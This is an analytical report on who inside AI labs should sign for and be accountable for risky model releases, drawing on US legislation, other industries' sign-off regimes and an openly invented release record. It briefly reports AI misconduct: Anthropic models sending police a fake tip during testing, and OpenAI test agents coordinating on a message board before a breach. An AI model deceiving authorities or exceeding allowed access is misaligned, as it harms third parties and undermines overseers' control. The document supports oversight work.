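These rules are of limited use for tracing decisions. Regulators choose the "directly responsible" people after a breach, and may not choose the person named on the registration form. Companies don't have to record who approved a particular model, or why. The rules also mostly concern illegal content, data and network security, so an executive who released a model with dangerous biological knowledge might not have broken any of them. Without a record made beforehand, regulators might also blame the wrong people, or choose whom to blame for political reasons.

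### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

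The two-page document sets out four steps for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its potential for cyberattacks and biological or chemical harm. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
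3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

This division of labour is sensible and resembles the European code. But the code puts particular executives in charge of the risks from their own work, whereas the accord does not specify who runs the controls. Nor does it require companies to identify who approves a release, have that person sign anything or record objections. "We believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely," the signatories wrote, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). An auditor could report that every control worked as designed without learning who had decided to accept the remaining risk.

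The person who signed the accord for a company may not be the one who has to keep its promise. Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI, but the company's own framework gives the final decision on releases to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates.

The accord also creates no penalty. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a voluntary statement of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump called it "morally binding" and added that the signatories' companies would be at stake if something went wrong. He also planned to appoint someone to oversee the agreement and a committee of about ten people to watch over the industry, according to Rugaber and colleagues. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Companies have since accepted deadlines for hiring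 auditors and setting up monitoring teams, which make the promises easier to check but no easier to enforce.

On 9 October, the government's new Super Intelligence Force took a sharper tone. It told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The warning came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing.

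### Proposals in Congress

The day after the signing, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents. He said an agent is like any other product, and whoever makes one recklessly should be held responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room. By 1 October he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

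The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which requires proof of intent. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill's two tests for liability. An agent's operator would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims.

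"Should have known" is a low bar for a crime, because it covers carelessness as well as deliberate risk-taking. A frontier lab would find it hard to deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it tests them for that, so the argument would be about its safeguards. In the invented release, a jury would have to decide whether it was reasonable to ship a filter that had stopped 37 of 40 attacks when the lab's own minimum was 39.

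Murphy said that executives could go to prison if their products do damage. Whether the bill would achieve that depends on who counts as a developer. If only the company does, prosecutors would still have to prove that an executive took part in the company's offence or helped to commit it. But they would have an offence to charge, which they mostly lack today, and a signed record of the decision would then matter much more to both prosecution and defence. The bill covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to an executive who overrode a warning about biological weapons.

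Other proposals would make companies easier to sue, which would give victims less reason to identify an individual. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October to help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Under the draft, a developer could be liable for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended the same principle at Hawley's hearing. Under that principle, a court would not need to determine who was careless. An earlier bill by Hawley and Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would allow product liability claims against AI companies (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

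A bipartisan House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, also focuses on companies. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down dangerous models. Each order would officially record the government's decision, but not who at the lab had chosen to keep the model running until then.

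The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that current law might hold nobody liable for an agent's crimes. Slabe's proposed offence would fill that gap. Weil's objection is strongest for criminal law. Ohm thinks existing rules on negligence and product liability can adapt in civil courts. But if the administration is relying on liability to make executives careful, the problem is that their companies will usually pay the penalty.

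The most detailed federal plan could also limit state laws. In June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Hecht and colleagues explain that it would require the largest developers to disclose information about their models and obtain outside audits, and would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment. A state that wanted a named officer to approve each training run might therefore have to wait, and companies would probably argue that the block also covers approval of a release, since that happens before deployment too. The sponsors were still asking for comments in July and had not introduced the bill.

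None of these proposals has become law. Hawley is at odds with much of his party, and other Republicans at his hearing worried more about falling behind China. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

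## How do other industries tie decisions to named people?

Bankers, drug makers and air force commanders already work under rules that tie particular risks to named people. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges also sign for consequential decisions, and that signing does not slow them down. They also mention Arthur Andersen, which signed Enron's accounts while Enron was paying it millions. A signature's value depends on the checking behind it, and industries differ considerably in how they make sure someone does that checking.

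### British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and reached most other financial firms in December 2019. The certification half covers less senior staff, whom firms must certify each year as fit for their jobs.

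The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority run the regime and must approve senior managers before they start. Under the FCA's *Guidance on Statements of Responsibilities and Responsibilities Maps* (2019), every senior manager needs a statement of responsibilities. Firms in the strictest category also need a map showing how management responsibilities are divided across the whole firm. Professional Adviser's *FCA unveils guidance ahead of SM&CR extension* gives a target of about 300 words for the statements, in positive language, so managers have to say what they are responsible for, not what they aren't.

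Reading the statements together on the map exposes gaps that are easy to miss, because each statement can look complete by itself. For example, if a lab's head of research "supports" model testing and its head of security "contributes to" it, nobody is in charge of testing.

When a firm breaks a rule, the regulators can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area if the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original legislation required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably. Parliament removed this requirement in May 2016, so the regulators have to prove that the manager hadn't. Managers still need good records because they will have to explain what they did.

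A case at the bank TSB gives an idea of what "reasonable" means for a technology launch. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed almost immediately. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready to run the system. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the supplier was ready. In the invented release, a chief executive who read that the safeguards were "broadly on track" would face a similar question about whether a person in that job should have asked for the numbers.

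The regulators have decided not to create a separate responsibility for AI. Noon explains in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (2026) that most of those they consulted opposed it. The manager who runs retail lending therefore answers for any AI used in lending, even if nobody has told them. This prevents a bank from blaming everything on a head of AI who has no say over lending, but it also makes people responsible for systems they may not understand. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance managers need. Noon, who advises boards on AI, warns that an AI update at the end of a routine meeting, with no substantive minutes, is evidence only that oversight was scheduled but not carried out.

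The Treasury and the regulators proposed reforms in July 2025 that aim to halve the regime's burden on firms. Fewer posts would need advance approval, and the certification rules would move out of statute so that the regulators could simplify them. The FCA also proposed letting firms report changes to managers' statements every six months instead of after each change. The regulator's copy could then be months out of date when something went wrong.

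A lab could adopt statements of responsibilities and a responsibilities map without waiting for a law. The FCA isn't a regulated firm, but its *Applying the Senior Managers Regime* describes how it does this for its own leaders. Some of the FCA's powers belong only to its board, and a lab's map would have to deal with the same complication. Anthropic's map, for example, would have to show when a Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as from the two officials.

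### American company accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 makes the chief executive and the chief financial officer of a public company certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, and confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in them. Officers can't soften the wording, which the Securities and Exchange Commission prescribes, or have someone else sign under a power of attorney.

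Section 906 adds a second certificate and makes it a crime for an officer to certify a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements, but not to do so by honest mistake. The penalty is up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the officer does so wilfully.

No chief executive can check every invoice, so many companies have built chains of sub-certification. The head of a division signs a certificate for the chief executive, the division's accountants sign one for its head, and so on down. The act doesn't require these certificates, but executives want them because they would rather not sign on trust.

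A chain like this could stop managers at a lab from softening bad news as they pass it up. In the invented release, the evaluation lead would certify that 3 of 40 attacks succeeded, when the limit was 1. Her manager could still write "slightly above target", but would have to sign that description and attach her certificate. However, a chief executive may collect signatures mainly to have someone else to blame. If every certificate is limited to what the signatory knew, the certificates may all miss a problem. People who sign the same form every quarter may also stop reading it.

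Anthropic will come under these rules if its planned share sale goes ahead. Its chief executive and finance chief would then have to certify its annual reports, and section 302 covers false statements anywhere in a report, not only in the accounts. If an annual report described how Anthropic decides whether to release a model, both officers would be certifying that the description was accurate, but not that any particular release was wise.

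### American weapons

Before a US military programme exposes anyone to a known hazard, an official has to accept the risk, and the greater the risk, the more senior the official must be. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) sets out how to grade the risk. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 revision as the current edition.

Engineers rate how bad an accident could be on a four-level scale. The top category, "catastrophic", includes any accident that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. They then rate how likely the accident is, from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A grid converts the two ratings into a risk level. Engineers can also rate a hazard as "eliminated", but only if it no longer exists. Training and warning labels can't justify that rating.

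The standard leaves the choice of official to the department's acquisition rules. For a catastrophic accident, the grid and the 2015 version of those rules together gave this result:

| Probability of the accident | Risk level | Who could accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High | The acquisition chief of the military service or agency |
| Remote | Serious | An executive in charge of a group of programmes |
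| Improbable | Medium | The programme's own manager |

If engineers rate an accident as "improbable" rather than "remote", the decision to accept the risk drops to the programme manager, who also has a budget and a deadline to meet. Whoever assigns the probability therefore has a good deal of power, and a record that named only the official who accepted the risk would leave that person out.

For serious and high risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must formally agree before an official accepts the risk. The representative must be of equivalent rank to that official, which makes an objection harder to dismiss. The programme logs every acceptance, and the government keeps the supporting documents and a record of the system's exact configuration for as long as the system exists. If later accidents or new data change the risk estimate, an official must accept the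 revised risk.

The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate official is willing to accept without further safeguards. This definition is circular but realistic, because engineers can reduce a risk and describe what remains, but somebody then has to decide whether to accept it.

The model in the invented release might help criminals attack a hospital, so the possible accident would be catastrophic. The head of product would have been too junior to accept the risk unless the lab could show that such an accident was improbable. It is less clear who would have spoken for the people exposed to the risk, because the hospital wasn't a customer and had no reason to know that the model existed.

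### The electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. NERC's current standard on security management, *CIP-003-9*, requires each power company to identify a senior manager for cybersecurity by name and document any change within 30 days. It took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the grid's regional enforcement bodies.

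The manager may delegate certain decisions, but only in writing. The document must give the date, the exact actions delegated and the delegate's name or title, and the manager must approve it. Companies keep the evidence for three years, or longer if they have broken the rules. FERC's *Order No. 918* (2026) approved a successor standard, NERC's *CIP-003-11*, which keeps these requirements. Taking 35 days to record a new manager is in the mildest category of violation under the new standard, and never naming one is in the most serious.

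Folkerth's *CIP low impact from the ground up* advises power companies on how to comply. He insists that the manager be one person, not a team or a job title, and that the appointment be dated so that auditors can check there was never a gap. In an earlier version of the rules, he found only three places where the manager could delegate an approval. Small discrepancies can cause trouble. Folkerth has seen a delegate who was appointed by title sign without giving the title, and approvals where the name didn't match the one on the delegation. The best solution he has seen is to attach a copy of the delegation to everything the delegate signs.

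He also observes that it is easy to assign responsibility but hard to grant authority. A manager without staff, a budget and power over every business unit will seem like a figurehead.

Of the six systems, this would be the easiest for a lab to copy, since one dated page would be enough to start. It would show who Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was on a given day, and whether Altman had designated someone else to approve a release. But the standard makes the named manager responsible for the programme as a whole, and the manager's main routine duty is to approve security policies at least once every 15 months. An investigator could still struggle to find out who had approved a particular change to a substation. A delegation also remains valid after the manager who made it has left, so a delegate could be using authority that the new manager has never considered.

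### European medicines

A drug company can't sell a batch of medicine in the European Union until a Qualified Person has certified it. EU law requires this person to have a relevant scientific degree and practical experience. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) explains the job in detail.

The Qualified Person certifies that the company made and tested the batch according to good manufacturing practice and the medicine's marketing authorisation (the official permission to sell it). The Qualified Person must personally make sure that the factory's licence permits the certification, that the batch meets any extra national requirements, and that the certification is entered in a register. The guidance lists 21 further matters, such as supplier audits, staff training and test results, which the Qualified Person may leave to trained staff or outside firms. The Qualified Person remains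 responsible for all of these matters and needs continuing evidence that relying on other people's work is safe.

Several Qualified Persons can share responsibility for a batch made at several sites if they all agree in writing who covers what. The company keeps the register available to inspectors for at least five years. Until the batch is certified, it stays where it was made or travels under quarantine to another approved site. The company needs physical or electronic barriers to keep it from being moved into saleable stock by mistake.

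If something unexpected goes wrong during manufacture, the Qualified Person may certify the batch only if it meets its registered specifications and an assessment concludes that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. These conditions apply even if a competitor is about to launch.

This would have prevented anyone from certifying the model in the invented release, because three attacks succeeded and the specification allowed only one. The barrier is also worth copying. A lab could set up its deployment system to block any model without a valid certificate, so that a launch could never go ahead simply because nobody had stopped it.

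But the Qualified Person has a narrower job than a lab's chief executive. The Qualified Person only checks that each batch is the medicine the regulators approved. Regulators have already decided that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, and the company holding the marketing authorisation is ultimately responsible for the medicine over its lifetime.

### Nimrod and the duty holders

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published the Nimrod Review in October 2009. He concluded that fuel had most probably reached a very hot air duct, and that the danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

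The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod that should have caught the problem. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, presented it as finished in 2004 although about 40 per cent of the hazards were still "open" and 30 per cent were "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave thought people had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. He named and criticised ten people from the ministry and both companies. He also found that years of reorganisation and cuts had diluted responsibility for airworthiness within the ministry.

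The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, and a system of duty holders followed. These are commanders who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. There are three levels. A station commander usually manages the risk from day to day, a more senior officer is responsible for a larger group of aircraft, and the head of the service is at the top. Each must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which in British safety law means that reducing it further would take effort or money grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A duty holder who can't do this must pass the risk to the next level or stop the flying. Engineers and manufacturers advise duty holders, but the duty holders remain accountable.

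The duty lasts as long as the commander holds the post, so it covers an aircraft that was safe last year but has since developed leaks. A lab could likewise make someone responsible for a model while it is in use, or for a long series of tests. If OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face breach had had a duty holder, the on-call staff who noticed the agents' message board and the team that saw warning signs in May would have known whom to alert. This would have helped only if the duty holder had the power to stop a test that executives wanted finished quickly.

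### The signature on the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the very cold weather on its way would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters and let hot gas escape. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

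NASA managers on the conference call challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's team left the call to talk privately. Jerald Mason, a senior manager, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement.

NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing, with a signature. Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's booster project and was its senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign. His boss in Utah, Joe Kilminster, signed instead and faxed the page. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

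McDonald's refusal to sign proved that he had objected before anyone knew the outcome, which made him a credible witness afterwards. Kilminster's signature helped too, because the presidential commission that investigated the accident could see who had signed off on the launch for Thiokol and ask him why.

But the refusal didn't delay the launch, because NASA had asked for a signature from Thiokol, and another manager could supply it. The signed page included a statement that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive, but no mention that the company's own engineers still objected. McDonald kept arguing against the launch, and NASA's managers told him they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the bitter argument over the seals, and the signed page misled them because it showed only Thiokol's approval.

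Thiokol took responsibilities away from McDonald after he told the commission what had happened. It restored him under pressure from Congress, and he then led the redesign of the boosters.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named decision-maker, and they want to prevent the company from erasing the trail by replacing that person. The Challenger launch suggests applying the same rule to a person who refuses to approve a decision. McDonald refused to sign off on the launch, and Kilminster signed instead. If McDonald's refusal and the engineers' original advice had automatically gone to the NASA official with the final say, replacing him would have achieved much less. A European drug company could also look for a more obliging Qualified Person, but the replacement would have to certify the batch against the same written specification. Kilminster was signing a judgement about whether the evidence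 was good enough, with no agreed test to check it against.

### When people must sign, and what they can delegate

| System | What triggers a signature or acceptance | Who is responsible | What they can delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime | Appointment, or a significant change of duties | The senior manager for each area | Tasks, if they supervise them properly |
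| Sarbanes-Oxley | Every quarterly and annual report | Chief executive and finance chief | The checking, but not the signature |
| MIL-STD-882E | Exposing people, equipment or the environment to a known risk | An official whose rank depends on the risk | The analysis. Separate rules set the rank of whoever accepts the risk |
| CIP-003 | A new manager, and a policy review at least every 15 months | One named senior manager | A few approvals, in a dated document |
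| EU medicines | Every batch | A Qualified Person | Most of the checks, but not the certification |
| UK military aviation | Appointment, then a continuing duty | A commander at one of three levels | Tasks, but not accountability |

What triggers a signature would matter a great deal at a lab. In August and September 2026, OpenAI paused some of its internal work on GPT-6 Astra, released the model to businesses and shelved its successor. A quarterly certificate would have covered all three decisions with one signature. A rule like the one for medicines would have covered the release, but not the months of internal use before it. The weapons standard's trigger suits a lab best, because staff and outsiders can be exposed to a model's risks long before anyone can buy it.

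Most of the systems let a responsible person delegate the work of checking while keeping the final responsibility. The grid standard is looser because it lets a delegate give some approvals outright, but it requires a document showing the delegation. OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks also allow delegation, but don't commit the companies to publishing such a document.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

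The weapons standard depends on estimates of severity and probability, and labs have trouble with both. The standard's top severity category starts at a single death, so a model that might help to kill one person would get the same severity rating as one that might help to kill a million. Anthropic's threshold for a catastrophe is higher but has the same limitation. Probability is even harder to estimate. Engineers can use the record of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will fail, but past records are a weaker guide to what hackers will do, because hackers look for ways around safety tests.

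Even for ordinary software, the military standard *MIL-STD-882E* warns that past data can't give the probability that a particular function will fail. It therefore has engineers rate software by how much control it has and how bad the consequences of failure could be, and requires more thorough analysis and testing as these increase. A lab could similarly require a more senior executive to sign off on a model that acts without supervision than on one that only answers questions. This would avoid relying on a falsely precise probability, but the executive would still not know how likely an accident was.

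AI models also change faster than most things people sign off on. A Qualified Person may certify hundreds of batches of the same medicine, and an air force flies the same type of aircraft for decades. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and shelved its successor within a month. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish two figures for each generation of model: how long it took to build, and how long outside reviewers with full access took to finish a set of checks agreed beforehand. They add that a long review can be inadequate and a short one excellent. They worry more about "review debt", which arises when a lab starts on the next model before it has dealt with the questions left over from the last. An executive who signs off in that position may be honest but have very little evidence on which to base the decision.

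AI developers also have few settled standards to sign against. Finance chiefs sign against accounting rules that thousands of companies share, and Qualified Persons sign against a specification that a regulator has approved. In the invented release, the lab chose its own limit of 1 in 40 and could have raised it to 4 in 40 the day before the launch. A certificate of compliance would then have been true without showing whether the model was safe.

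The British systems handle this better, because "reasonable steps" and "as low as reasonably practicable" call for judgement rather than a detailed rulebook. But regulators and courts often judge what is reasonable partly by what others in the same business do, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. If all of them tested badly, bad testing might look normal. An American appeals court faced a similar argument in 1932, after two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The court held the tugs' owners liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

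## What would a lab's decision record contain?

Someone reading a decision record after an accident needs to know who made the decision, what that person knew and who disagreed, and needs some reason to believe the record. The most developed proposal for such a record at AI labs came in October 2026 from Rosenbacke, two other researchers based in Sweden, and Martin McKee of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

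### The Rosenbacke proposal

They count someone as being in control only if that person can spot serious problems, contest a decision, and stop or reverse its effects, and would face consequences for not acting. They want labs to say publicly who inside the company can block a decision and who is accountable for approving it, who outside the company checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it.

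An answer must meet four requirements. It must name a person, so that there is someone to question afterwards. It must give the date when the arrangement took or will take effect. It must include a number that somebody else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that someone has used, or tested with independent observers, or admit that neither has happened. OpenAI could cite GPT-6.1 Astra as its stop, but it would fail the first requirement because its framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or an unnamed designee.

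The record itself has five stages:

1. Who supplied the evidence.
2. Who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said.
3. Who decided.
4. Whether anyone could still stop the decision and undo it.
5. What happened afterwards.

The public would see a summary showing that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and how it turned out. The summary would also name anyone who overrode a warning. The evidence and the challengers' names would go only to a supervisor, so that a junior employee could object without being punished. The lab would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld.

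The proposal uses "supervisor" to mean an independent team inside the lab, with an employee's access, funding the lab doesn't control and the power to halt certain actions. According to the proposal, no lab appears to have described an outsider with that power. Until one exists, the full record has no independent reader, and the public has to trust the lab's summary. The proposal accepts this for now and recommends that labs start by publishing, which needs nobody's permission, with contracts and laws to follow.

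Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if labs adopted the idea. They disclose this, and report no funding for the paper. They list fifty historical precedents, from football referees to double-entry bookkeeping, but describe them as illustrations, not evidence that the scheme would work at a lab. The five stages are a sound outline, but a lab would still have to decide when to start a record, who must sign it and how to keep it safe.

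### Which decisions need a record

A lab makes thousands of technical choices a week, and recording them all would make the few that matter hard to find. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) limits decision records to questions that an agreed rule doesn't settle. A question may be open because people disagree, the evidence is incomplete, or the answer depends on something that could change. An ordinary log is enough for everything else. Brandes, an independent researcher, developed this approach for matters such as labelling data and clearing images for publication, but it suits a lab well. A model that clearly passes every test needs only a log entry before staff move it to the next stage, unless they still have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

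That test alone would still catch plenty of harmless arguments about engineering. A lab could add a second condition: the decision must affect what a model can do or reach, who can use it, or what the company will learn about its dangers. Both conditions would often hold when someone wants to:

- start a large training run, or restart one after an incident
- give a model more users, internet access or passwords
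- weaken a safeguard, including during a test
- change a safety limit, skip a planned test or choose which training environments to filter out
- class an incident as minor, or let a run continue after an alert
- go ahead after a missed limit or a safety warning.

The fifth trigger would have applied at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, when on-call staff let the test continue despite the alert about the agents' message board. They could have recorded in three lines what they had seen, why they thought it safe to continue, and what would change their minds. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July could then have searched for earlier alerts about the same service and found the message board. To get such records written at night, the alert software could keep each case open until someone enters a name and a reason.

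Some decisions that shape an incident look like routine test design. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the breach, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. A hard test can reasonably include tasks that may be impossible, but a lab should record the decision to give them to highly persistent agents with reduced safeguards, even if a team leader can sign it.

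Halting a run should never have to wait for paperwork, so whoever halts it can explain why the next day. Anyone who wants to continue a run should write down the reason first.

### Who has to accept the risk

The American weapons standard gives greater risks to more senior officials, but it relies on estimates of probability that labs can't make reliably. Labs haven't settled how much risk they will tolerate either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave all twelve companies less than 25 per cent for defining their tolerance, and often couldn't tell who had the final decision or a veto. A workable scale could use conditions that staff can observe:

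| Residual risk | When it applies | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model meets every limit, and staff could undo any likely harm | The head of the team using the model |
| Medium | The model meets every limit, but a failure could help to kill someone or break into another organisation | The executive in charge of research or product, after the head of safety has commented |
| High | The model misses a limit, staff skip a required test, or someone wants to override a safety recommendation | The chief executive, who must tell the board's safety committee before going ahead |
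| Extreme | A failure could cause a catastrophe as the lab defines it, and nobody could undo the decision | The chief executive and the board's safety committee, who must both agree |

Most public releases of a frontier model would rate at least medium. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous biological knowledge would rate extreme, since the lab could never recall the copies.

The risk rating determines who has to sign, so the record needs to name whoever set the rating. The person who wants to go ahead shouldn't choose the rating. If two qualified people disagree on it, the higher rating should apply until someone more senior settles the matter in writing.

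An executive who delegates signing authority should do so in a dated document that names the delegate, lists the decisions covered and gives an expiry date. The delegation should also lapse when either person changes jobs. Every record the delegate signs should show both names, so that the decision can still be traced to the executive. The chief executive should not delegate authority to accept a high or extreme risk, except during an absence that the board has approved.

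### What the signatory has to write

Objections have to go into the record before the decision, in the objector's own words. Rosenbacke and colleagues want at least one challenge from somebody whose pay and promotion don't depend on going ahead. The decision-maker then marks each objection as accepted or overridden and gives a reason. If they do neither, the record should show that they ignored the objection. If one person refuses to sign and another signs instead, the refusal should stay attached to the record. Thiokol's page before the Challenger launch didn't include the refusal.

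The recorded reason for overriding a warning has to address that warning. "Customers are waiting" explains why the lab wants to launch, but not why a failed safeguard is tolerable. The record should still include any commercial reasons that influenced the decision, because a reviewer can't assess a trade-off without seeing both sides.

Brandes asks ten questions of any decision record, and two of them cover points that Rosenbacke's five stages don't clearly include. One is what the approval does not establish. Staff may treat "approved for release" as "safe for any use", including uses nobody tested. The other is what must stay true for the approval to hold. If a lab releases a model because extra staff will watch for misuse, the approval should lapse when those staff move to another project, even if nobody remembers to withdraw it.

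The signatory also needs to state what would reverse the decision. A useful condition names an event that staff can detect, an action, and a person who can take it without asking permission. A promise to "monitor the situation" is too vague because it commits nobody to a specific action. The record also needs a review date, after which the approval expires unless someone renews it.

### The invented release, completed

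The model in the invented release did not meet the lab's limit for its cyber safeguard. Under the scale above, this is a high risk, which only the chief executive can accept. The names and details below are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release model version 4.2 to all paying customers at 09:00 on 14 April 2026 |
| Why it needs a decision | The cyber safeguard missed its limit, and the safety committee advises waiting |
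| Evidence | 3 of 40 attacks succeeded, against a limit of 1. Supplied by Joan Mwale, evaluation lead, on 10 April, with the full results and the filter's version number |
| Uncertainty | The true success rate of such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent |
| Residual risk | High. Rated by Mwale |
| Objection | Peter Strand, for the safety committee, 13 April, 10:00: wait until 21 April and run 400 more attacks |
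| Case for going ahead | Colin Farrow, head of product: a rival will launch on 16 April |
| Decision-maker | Hanna Lindqvist, chief executive. No delegation |
| Answer to the objection | Overridden. The sample is small, a delay would lose customers to the rival, and extra monitoring will limit the danger |
| Must stay true | Staff review 2,000 conversations flagged for hacking each day until 14 May, up from 1,000 |
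| Not covered | Agents that run without supervision, or any version with a different filter |
| Reversal | If staff confirm two successful attacks within 24 hours, the on-call safety lead restricts the model's coding tools without asking anyone |
| Review date | 14 May. The approval expires if nobody renews it |
| Board informed | Safety committee of the board, 13 April, 17:10 |
| Signed | Lindqvist, 13 April, 17:40 |
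| Added later | 2 May: a hospital reports a break-in. Staff had confirmed one successful attack that week, too few to trigger the restriction |

Investigators would now know that Lindqvist made the decision and saw the actual test result rather than a summary that described the safeguards as "broadly on track". Farrow argued for the launch but didn't approve it. Mwale reported the problem accurately, and Strand objected before anyone knew about the hospital.

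The page also makes the reasoning easier to criticise. Lindqvist used the small sample as a reason to launch, but the safeguard could be much worse than a small test suggested as well as better, so the sample size supports Strand's request for more attacks at least as strongly. Lindqvist could also have launched on time and run the 400 attacks during the first week, which nobody seems to have considered. A reviewer might also ask who set the trigger at two confirmed attacks when one was enough to harm a hospital.

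The inquiry still couldn't tell whether Lindqvist's written reasons were her real ones, whether she understood the range from 2 to 20 per cent, what Farrow said to her in the corridor, or whether Mwale's team had left out a more effective kind of attack. Investigators would need the criminals' conversations with the model to learn whether the failed filter made the hospital break-in possible. Brandes separates the quality of a record from the quality of the decision. A true and complete record of a bad decision is still a good record, because a reviewer can use it to find the mistake.

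### How to keep the record from changing

The page is of little use if the company can quietly rewrite it after an accident. The company's own clock is weak evidence of when the page was written, since an administrator can change it. An outside time-stamping service can confirm that a file existed by a particular moment, which would show that Lindqvist's page existed before the launch, though not when she made up her mind. Brandes's software flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision it describes. For a release, a lab should be stricter and require the record first.

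Later edits are harder to hide in a hash-chained log. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single comma produces a different one. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone changed "3 of 40" to "1 of 40" in the entry for 13 April, its new hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. To correct a mistake, people add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged.

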